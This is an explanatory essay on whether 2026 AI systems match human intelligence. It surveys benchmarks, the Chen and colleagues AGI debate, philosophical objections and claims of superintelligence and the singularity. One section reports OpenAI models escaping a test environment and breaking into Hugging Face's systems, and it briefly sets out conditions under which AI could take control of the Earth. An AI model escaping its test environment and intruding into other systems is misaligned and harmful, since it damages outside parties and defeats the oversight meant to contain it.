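Until recently, machines were clearly worse than people at using ordinary computer programs. OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, has 369 tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and a program checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. Computer science students who hadn't used the particular software before completed about 72% of the tasks, while the best model at the time completed 12%. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7%, about the same as the students. People who use the software every day would presumably do better than the students.

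Models can do most of a task well and still fail to complete it. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to build a web page for practising chess endgames, with three positions in which the player can checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but none could reliably complete the whole task. Most often the chess positions were invalid. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check, which can't happen in a legal game.

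A novice programmer might have struggled with the board, but would probably have tried the endgames before calling the page finished. These pages would score highly on a test that gave credit for each working part, but someone who wanted to practise chess couldn't use them.

Research is harder to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results on one of the papers.

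The sample was only two papers, and the judges may have been harder to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the study contrasts sharply with mathematics, where someone had already stated the Riemann hypothesis exactly and a computer could check a proof of it. The agents in this study had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer the question and whether the evidence was good enough.

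Robots do worst at tasks most adults hardly think about. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, teams programmed a simulated household robot to do 50 chores, such as tidying and preparing food. The winner scored 26%, including credit for partly completed chores. The organisers had collected 10,000 demonstrations in which people operated the same kind of simulated robot by remote control, so the robot's body could do the chores and the weakness was in its software.

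Robots' performance also varies between physical tasks. The fastest humanoid robot in Beijing's 2025 half-marathon took 2 hours 40 minutes. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the men's world record. Running along a prepared route requires repeating a similar movement thousands of times, whereas every kitchen is different. The household result is also a year old, and the gap may have narrowed since then because robotics is changing quickly.

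### Why the profile is so uneven

One explanation is that models become good at tasks that reinforcement learning can reward, which requires an easy way to recognise good answers. Mathematics has known answers and proof checkers, and programming has automatic tests, so a model can practise on millions of problems without a person marking any of them. A wedding plan has no such test, and its flaws may not show until the day itself. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

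This fits the results in mathematics and programming but not those in persuasion, where there is no equivalent of a proof checker. Models may have become persuasive because they learn from the vast number of arguments people have written, and because developers train chatbots to give answers people prefer.

A second explanation is that text leaves out much of what people do. Mineault and colleagues point out that text records the results of thinking but seldom the thinking itself. A mathematical paper, for example, usually gives the finished argument but not the approaches its author abandoned and why. Much social interaction happens in private, and people almost never write down how they do physical tasks such as clearing a table.

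Mineault and colleagues use the term "cognitive dark matter" for abilities that shape behaviour but hardly appear in training data. Their list includes metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), switching strategy, learning throughout life and understanding other people's feelings. In their chess example, they repeatedly told a coding agent that its positions were wrong. The agent had already loaded software that could have checked them. It had the skill to solve the problem but didn't recognise that it needed to use it, and kept trying to invent positions in the same way.

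They also examined 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported when releasing models in late 2025. Most tested abilities such as planning and logical reasoning. Few tested the neglected abilities, although ARC-AGI-2 requires players to adapt to new rules and another benchmark involves cooperating with customers. If developers improve the abilities they measure, weaknesses in the others will last longer.

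The survey suggests, but can't show, that missing tests cause the weaknesses. Its categories came from another team's review of which human abilities AI researchers had explored, and GPT-5.2, a language model, sorted the benchmarks into them. Some abilities may go untested because models are bad at them and companies prefer to publish good scores. The persuasion results also fit the categories poorly, since social reasoning and emotional intelligence are supposed to be among the least developed abilities.

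The researchers propose training models on recordings of people's eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity while they work, starting with a test on about 500 hours of data. But models have already improved greatly at adapting to unknown rules, one of the weaknesses the researchers identify, apparently without any such data. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 came only six months after the best model scored 0.5%. This supports the view that abilities improve once developers have a good test for them, and weakens the case that developers need such recordings.

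### Whether people are just as uneven

A common reply is that human abilities are uneven too. Brilliant mathematicians can be very bad at languages, and almost nobody can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head, which a calculator does instantly. METR's data supports this reply, since people who could complete some very long tasks failed many short ones. If odd failures disqualify machines, they should also count against people.

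Human weaknesses are easier to allow for than a model's because people have a lifetime's experience of other people and can usually guess what someone will find difficult. If a builder can design a staircase, her client can safely assume that she'll notice a missing step. A similar assumption about a model may be wrong, as the chess pages show. Mineault and colleagues argue that models' failures are "alien" as well as frequent, and that this makes the systems harder to rely on.

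People can also work around weaknesses they know about. Someone with a poor memory writes lists, and a student who gets a bad mark for a rushed essay may start the next one earlier. Models could do the same, since they have tools for many of their weaknesses, but they have to recognise those weaknesses first. Mineault and colleagues cite several studies in which models consistently overestimated their own abilities. People do this too, though the researchers think human mistakes about ability are often reasonable guesses from limited experience.

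Neither difference is permanent. Users learn where a model fails, and a developer can add a program that checks its work. Machine failures also seem strange partly because people are used to human ones, such as a mathematician who can prove a theorem but forgets where she put her keys. But employers have to use the systems they have now, and unexpected weaknesses do more damage than those people plan for.

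### Whether the gaps are closing

In mathematics, the change took less than a year. In February 2026, OpenAI tried a model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge whose authors already knew the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the authors solved them. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a previously unresolved conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. The Riemann proof came three months after Claude's failed attempt.

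Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 have risen just as fast. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, though on a slightly different set of problems. Experts didn't expect progress this fast. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026.

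METR's results also show rapid improvement on longer software tasks. Mineault and colleagues calculate that the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from four minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Mythos. The 80% horizon stayed at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and they interpret this as a gap with people that hasn't closed since GPT-4.

If the ratio between the task lengths a system can complete 80% and 50% of the time stays the same, both lengths grow at the same rate, and tasks that were once too long become routine. At a ratio of 0.19, Mythos would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. GPT-4 failed half of the tasks that lasted four minutes. Small improvements at each step can produce gains this large. In a simple model of errors, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps a system can complete with any given reliability.

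The unchanged ratio suggests that models improved mainly by making fewer mistakes, not by getting much better at recovering from them. A system that makes fewer mistakes can still fail badly if it doesn't notice one. Mineault and colleagues expected later models to get their chess example right, possibly before anyone read about it, but thought the next failures would remain hard to predict.

There is less evidence that the gap is closing in open-ended research, because researchers only recently began testing machines on it and have no comparable results from a year earlier. A proper test would repeat the study by Kirgis and colleagues with newer models, more papers and judges who didn't know whether a person or a machine had done the work.

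## Do today's systems already match or exceed human intelligence as a whole?

In 2026 an AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A year earlier, leading models couldn't reliably make a web page of valid chess puzzles. Whether such systems are as intelligent as people overall depends partly on how much failures like this count against them. Four academics argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that these failures matter little, and that AI already has human-level general intelligence. Elon Musk and others have since made the much stronger claim that superintelligence has arrived.

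### The case that general intelligence has arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Its writers, who include two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, say this requires both breadth, or ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance in each. They give no exact threshold. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think any threshold would be arbitrary, but that we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic.

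Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists four things they don't require of a machine. The first two are perfection and mastery of every task, neither of which any person has. An octopus can control eight arms independently, for example, but nobody thinks less of human intelligence because people can't. A machine also doesn't have to think as humans do, since the brain may be only one way of producing intelligence. Nor does it have to be superintelligent, since no human is.

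Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is roughly the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The expert level includes gold-medal results at international olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent creative work. The top level is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that the best language models had reached the first two levels by early 2026, and that a system doesn't need to reach the third to match human intelligence.

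The Turing test is the weakest part of this evidence. The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls it "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence" in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. In 2014 the simple chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and gaps in knowledge. The expert level is much harder to reach with such tricks, so the case depends mostly on that level.

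Chen and colleagues argue from these results to intelligence by inference to the best explanation. If someone can write working programs, prove theorems and explain jokes, the best explanation is that they are intelligent. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that when we judge other people we "do not attempt to peer inside their heads", and that we should judge machines the same way. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for language models.

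### A body, goals, mistakes and slow learning

Chen and colleagues also respond to several arguments that language models are not intelligent. One is that the models have no body. The researchers reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence.

Two readers of Daily Nous thought this argument was too hasty. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body and chose his own goals, and that people usually require a body because an intelligent being must respond to feedback from its surroundings. Daniel Story noticed a tension with the definition. If general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks people do, and controlling one's movements is one of them, then a radio alien might be intelligent without having general intelligence.

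The Hawking example shows that someone who is already intelligent can remain so while hardly moving, but not that intelligence can develop without a body. Language models are now some evidence that much of it can. They can also get feedback without a body, for example when they run a program and read the error message. The objection is more serious for household chores, where robots still do very badly.

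Another objection is that language models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could give accurate answers but spoke only when asked. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* replies that being general means coping with new situations, where nobody has specified the task. If a person always has to decide what is worth doing, the general intelligence may belong to the person using the model.

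Models can at least choose their own intermediate goals. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes telling a new Anthropic model in November 2026 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and waterworks local governments were planning, and read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Even a good business plan may not earn $20,000, and Mollick still set the overall aim. But most employees also work toward aims set by someone else, so needing to be given an aim is a weak reason to deny that a system is intelligent. Another commenter on Leiter Reports adds that researchers have already built agents that set their own goals, and that companies avoid selling them because they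 would be unpredictable.

Models make up facts, but Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and state them confidently. This shows that mistakes don't rule out intelligence, but the number and kind of mistakes could still matter, and people are usually better than models at recognising what they don't know.

They answer the objection about slow learning by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if the rules changed, the fast learner would probably be ahead again within months. Models' recent success at unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 answers the objection better. One critic on Leiter Reports would also require equal performance from the same energy and space. Without that requirement, he writes, we might fire a projectile from a huge cannon, compare its path with a bird's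 and announce that we had achieved flight.

### Whether test results show generality

Critics also question how Chen and colleagues interpret the test results. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, that benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions. Developers also train models on the benchmarks themselves or on very similar material. The critics cite a study of medical AI in which small changes to the questions made models unreliable. The models still answered accurately when researchers removed key information, such as a scan, so those answers could not have depended on it.

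They also point to the economy. If AI had general intelligence, they would expect it to transform work, yet the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker evidence, because Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, and the gains from a new technology depend on how fast companies reorganise around it as well as on what it can do.

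Their strongest point is that general intelligence has to include coping with unfamiliar situations. In early 2026 they could fairly say that models had solved mainly obscure mathematical problems, by recombining known techniques. That is much harder to say of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many of the best mathematicians had tried and failed to find. GPT-6 Astra also did well at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. But a machine can check a proof or a game score, so neither result is much evidence about work where nobody can easily say what a good answer is.

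Critics can also set the standard too high. Live Science reports that Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, devised ten tasks that an AI should do at least as well as the best human experts before it counts as AGI. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Chen and colleagues reply convincingly that no individual human can do all of these things, so failing the test can't show that a machine lacks the kind of general intelligence people have.

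Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to the original meaning of AGI, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. This definition supports their complaint that benchmarks are too narrow, but not their complaint that behaviour reveals too little about the processes behind it, because the Legg-Hutter score depends only on how much reward an agent's behaviour earns.

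They illustrate this second complaint with an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident even if the text included a warning that the evidence was uncertain. This is good evidence that people and models judged the sources differently. But the researchers found the difference by examining more behaviour, namely how confidence changed with the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that behaviour is a poor guide when researchers test it thoroughly.

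### Whether the known mechanism explains everything

A different reply is that people and language models aren't comparable because we know how the models work. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that when a person behaves intelligently, we have no explanation other than intelligence. He says a language model's behaviour can be explained without understanding, because engineers built it to predict tokens. In his view, showing that a machine is generally intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

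No computer could provide such evidence, because everything a working computer does follows from its mechanism. That would be true even of a perfect simulation of a human brain. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of brain cells, the same test would rule out people, but few of us would conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. Something can be intelligent even if we can fully explain how it works. Similarly, a chess program's code fully explains its moves, but it is still true that the program moved a bishop to protect its queen.

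We also know much less about language models than Vannacci suggests. "Predicting tokens" describes what developers train a network to do, but doesn't explain how the trained network does it. Bergen, one of the four academics, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Researchers have worked out a few of the methods. Commenters on Leiter Reports mention induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict whatever came after it. This procedure is simple but general, so it doesn't rely on stored answers. If a text says that Zorvath's favourite number is 61, induction heads help the model write "61" the next time the phrase appears, even though nobody called Zorvath was in its training data.

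Vannacci is right that knowing where a machine came from should affect how we interpret its behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this point in a comment on Daily Nous. A glance is normally enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. He argues that we can likewise treat the same answer differently, without bias, depending on whether it came from a person or from a machine built to produce such answers.

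Bayes' rule shows how much difference this can make:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(good answer | understands) ÷ P(good answer | doesn't understand)

Suppose you think it equally likely that a student does or doesn't understand contract law. A student who understands it answers a certain exam question well 90% of the time, and one who doesn't answers it well 1% of the time. After one good answer, the odds are 90 to 1 that the student understands. A model trained on thousands of similar answers might do well 60% of the time without understanding contract law, so the same answer from a model would make the odds only 1.5 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a familiar exam question is much better evidence about a student than about a model. Training on old answers helps much less with a problem that nobody has solved before, so solving one is again strong evidence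 of understanding.

### Block's lookup table

Maudlin goes further and holds that no output could ever be enough. His example is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Its programmers would write a table with a sensible reply to everything a judge could type in an hour-long conversation. When the judge types "Hello", the machine finds it in the table and copies the reply. After each later message, it looks up the whole conversation so far and copies the next reply. The machine would pass any Turing test of that length, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence its replies showed would belong to the programmers.

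Nobody could build the machine. English carries about four bits per token, so there are around 2^2,000 (10^602) things that a typical judge might type in 500 tokens. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even a table with one entry per atom could handle only a judge who typed about 50 words.

Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example is about what "intelligent" means. He is right about this. If an unintelligent machine could in principle do every task that can be done at a keyboard, then intelligence can't be the ability to do those tasks. This counts against Chen and colleagues' starting definition, which refers only to what a system can do.

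It counts much less against their inference. They claim that intelligence is the best explanation of what language models do, and a best explanation can be right even though another one is logically possible. The table's size matters here, because the parameters of a trillion-parameter model take up about 16 trillion bits, which is far too small to hold Block's table. A model that can sustain thousands of different conversations must therefore produce most of its replies by some method that needs less storage than looking up complete conversations. That method might be a large collection of shallow tricks, or it might deserve to be called reasoning.

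Maudlin thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being bigger than the universe. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. Block's machine also shows why it is worth looking inside a system, because if we found only a lookup table, we would stop crediting the system with intelligence, however good its conversation had been. So behaviour can make intelligence very likely, but information about the mechanism can still overturn that conclusion.

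### Whether intelligence requires understanding

Some critics are sure that computers don't understand anything, so they think neither better tests nor a closer look at a model's workings would help. Edward Feser argues in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that Chen and colleagues' definition fails to separate intelligence from imitation. A miner who defines gold as any yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he hasn't found fool's gold. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He considers skill at mathematics or language a result of this capacity, not the capacity itself.

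Feser argues that a system that proves theorems doesn't reason from one proposition to another, although it seems to. His reason is that a computer responds only to the physical form of symbols (their syntax) and not to their meaning (their semantics). He takes these terms from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man in a room with a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and gives excellent answers, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand the symbols it processes either.

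The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, yet the speaker does, so perhaps the man, the rulebook and the room understand it together. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders say the man's head would then contain two systems, one of which understood Chinese, and neither side has a test that would persuade the other.

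Feser also compares AI to stage magic. A conjuror's tricks never become real magic, however good they get, because we know the methods are ordinary. In the same way, he says, engineers design computers to imitate intelligence, so improving the computers only improves the imitation. He therefore rejects weighing up explanations, because he thinks it follows from what computers are that they only imitate intelligence.

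This comparison is circular, as the first reader to comment on Feser's article complained. Real magic would by definition require extraordinary methods, but nobody has shown that intelligence does. As far as we know, neurons also respond only to electrical and chemical signals, not to meanings. If that ruled out understanding in a computer, it would seem to rule it out in a brain too. Feser can answer this consistently because he believes the human intellect is not purely physical. But few of his opponents accept that, so the argument becomes one about human minds.

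An imitation of some things is as good as the real thing. A program that simulates adding two numbers really does add them, but a simulated storm gets no one wet. Proving a theorem is like addition, since a valid proof is valid whoever or whatever produced it. Feeling pain may be more like the storm. The dispute about understanding is largely about whether it is more like addition or more like a storm.

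Chen and colleagues treat it as more like addition. To the objection that language models lack a model of the world, they reply that this requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, a system that can predict how breakfast would change if water boiled at 70 degrees has some model of the world. Ali Hasan observes on Daily Nous that this contradicts Searle's argument and that they don't reply to it.

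Some complaints about models' understanding are about missing information, which makes them easier to test. Brian Leiter, a law professor who runs Leiter Reports, says researchers have found that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He explains that the models learn from written opinions, in which judges give only their official reasons and may not mention the influence of politics or a ruling's likely social effects. One reader answered that this makes the models ignorant, not unintelligent. Another thought developers could train a model to take such influences into account. If they succeeded, Leiter's example would no longer distinguish models from judges, but he says he would still regard the models as very good mimics.

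### Whether superintelligence is already here

Noah Smith avoids most of this dispute by arguing in Noahpinion that a machine with a computer's speed and memory needs only roughly human-level reasoning to be superintelligent. He suggests that language models may therefore have been only the "last mile" to superhuman intelligence.

Smith's example of what computers could do before language models is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In the 1970s mathematicians worked out that they could prove it by checking a large number of cases, and a computer did the checking. No person could realistically have checked them all, but people had to do the reasoning. He argues that the same machine can now do both the reasoning and the checking.

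If he is right, machines could be superintelligent without ever developing better judgement than people. He thinks this might happen because people may already be close to the limit of what is possible at some tasks. He writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when talking about where to have lunch. An AI could likewise be far ahead of people in mathematics and no better than a thoughtful friend at recommending films.

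Smith explains well how a system with ordinary reasoning could do extraordinary things, such as translating half a million lines of code in eleven days. But a mathematician using a computer in the 1970s already combined human reasoning with a computer's speed, so Smith needs to show that putting both in one system makes a large difference. It probably does when the person was the slowest part of the process, but the gain is much smaller when the work depends mainly on judgement.

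Smith's other argument is that humans came to dominate other animals without being better than them at everything. He bets that AI could take control of the Earth today if it also had three things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and an automated supply chain for making more AI. Robots and factories aren't part of intelligence, so the lack of them doesn't count against his claim. But the ability to keep learning from experience is arguably part of intelligence, so the comparison with animals doesn't show that today's systems have what dominance requires.

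Formal definitions of superintelligence usually require a system to be better than people at virtually every cognitive task. Yann LeCun applied a similar standard when Elon Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived. In a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he pointed out that no car could yet drive itself anywhere in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot came close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training.

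Other users replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars were already carrying passengers and driving better than people. The first reply weakens LeCun's comparison of learning speeds, though the billions of hours of driving data he cited are still far more than 17 years. The second doesn't answer him, because driving well in selected places is a lower standard than driving anywhere. His examples show that machines aren't better than people at everything. But Smith never claimed that they were, so he and LeCun could agree about what machines can do and still disagree about whether to call it "superintelligence".

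### The singularity statements of 2026

The singularity is a supposed point beyond which people can no longer predict or control technological progress, usually because AI has begun to improve itself faster and faster. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

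Musk had said much the same a few weeks before, citing such break-ins and AI's solutions to mathematical problems. He repeated it on 22 November, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he didn't say in the November post which model was superintelligent or offer any specific evidence. Both men run companies that sell AI. Altman had made a similar claim in June 2025, when he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon", according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*.

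Several experts thought the break-in was better evidence of OpenAI's poor security than of its models' intelligence. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that OpenAI hadn't isolated the test properly, and that the attack consisted of tedious, unsophisticated automation. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, also reject the idea, and The Week quotes them as calling the incident a "gross failure of security governance". But poor security doesn't rule out a capable model. Getting out of a poorly isolated test doesn't show much ingenuity, but carrying out a break-in afterwards shows some. Neither would be evidence of runaway self-improvement.

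In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, nobody who claims we have reached it has defined the term. Altman says that AI has advanced along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. If that is all he means, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against his claim.

Seth told Live Science that we shouldn't trust the feeling of having reached a turning point, because every point on an exponential curve looks like one. Suppose some measure of AI starts at 1 and doubles each year. When it reaches about 1,000, the next year will add as much as all the previous years put together, so the past looks flat and the future looks steep, just as they did when the measure was at 8.

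A runaway process would look different, because the doublings themselves would speed up. If the first took 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on, an infinite number would fit into two years:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Nothing real can double infinitely many times, so shortages of chips, energy or ideas would eventually stop the doubling. Still, if doubling times kept shrinking because AI was doing more of the research, that would be evidence for a singularity. Crowcroft accepts that AI is slowly taking over the work of improving AI, but adds that people have always used tools to make better tools. According to The Week, Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement.

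Even a real singularity wouldn't show that today's systems are more intelligent than people, because a singularity concerns how fast AI is improving. A system can improve very fast while still behind people, and it could also be ahead of them at nearly everything and then stop improving.

### Facts, definitions and what intelligence is

People who disagree about whether machines match human intelligence may be disagreeing about three different things, only one of which is what machines can do.

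| Kind of disagreement | Example | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Can models handle unfamiliar work that no program can mark? | New tasks, given to people and models, with judges who don't know which is which |
| Facts | Is AI speeding up its own development? | Measuring whether doubling times keep shrinking |
| Definitions | Must an AGI match a typical person, or the best expert in every field? | Saying which standard is meant, and why it suits the purpose |
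| Definitions | Does superintelligence require an advantage at virtually every task? | The same |
| What intelligence is | Could something be intelligent without grasping any meaning? | Philosophical argument, since both sides can accept the same test results |
| What intelligence is | Would a machine with perfect answers be intelligent if it only looked them up? | The same |

It is often impossible to tell whether people disagree about the facts or about what AGI means, because they don't define their terms. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. A month later Demis Hassabis said AGI was still two or three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level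 AI could arrive by 2028*. Earlier in the year he had named continual learning, memory and consistency among the problems still to solve. Huang and Hassabis may disagree about whether the latest models have these abilities, or about whether AGI requires them.

Mollick's verdict is easier to assess because he defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. By that standard, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Anyone who disagrees can dispute his examples or argue that AGI should include work away from a computer.

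A definition can be misleading even though it can't be true or false in the way a test result can. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* accepts that AI may have general intelligence in some sense, but objects that "AGI" suggests the androids of science fiction. The post treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This describes the evidence fairly, but it makes specifying the sense more important.

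Asking what would change each critic's mind helps identify the kind of disagreement. Marcus has named ten tasks, so future systems could prove him wrong by his own standard. LeCun's objection would be much weaker if a robot learned to do an eight-year-old's chores. Feser thinks a computer can only imitate intelligence, however well it performs, so no future result could settle his disagreement with Chen and colleagues.
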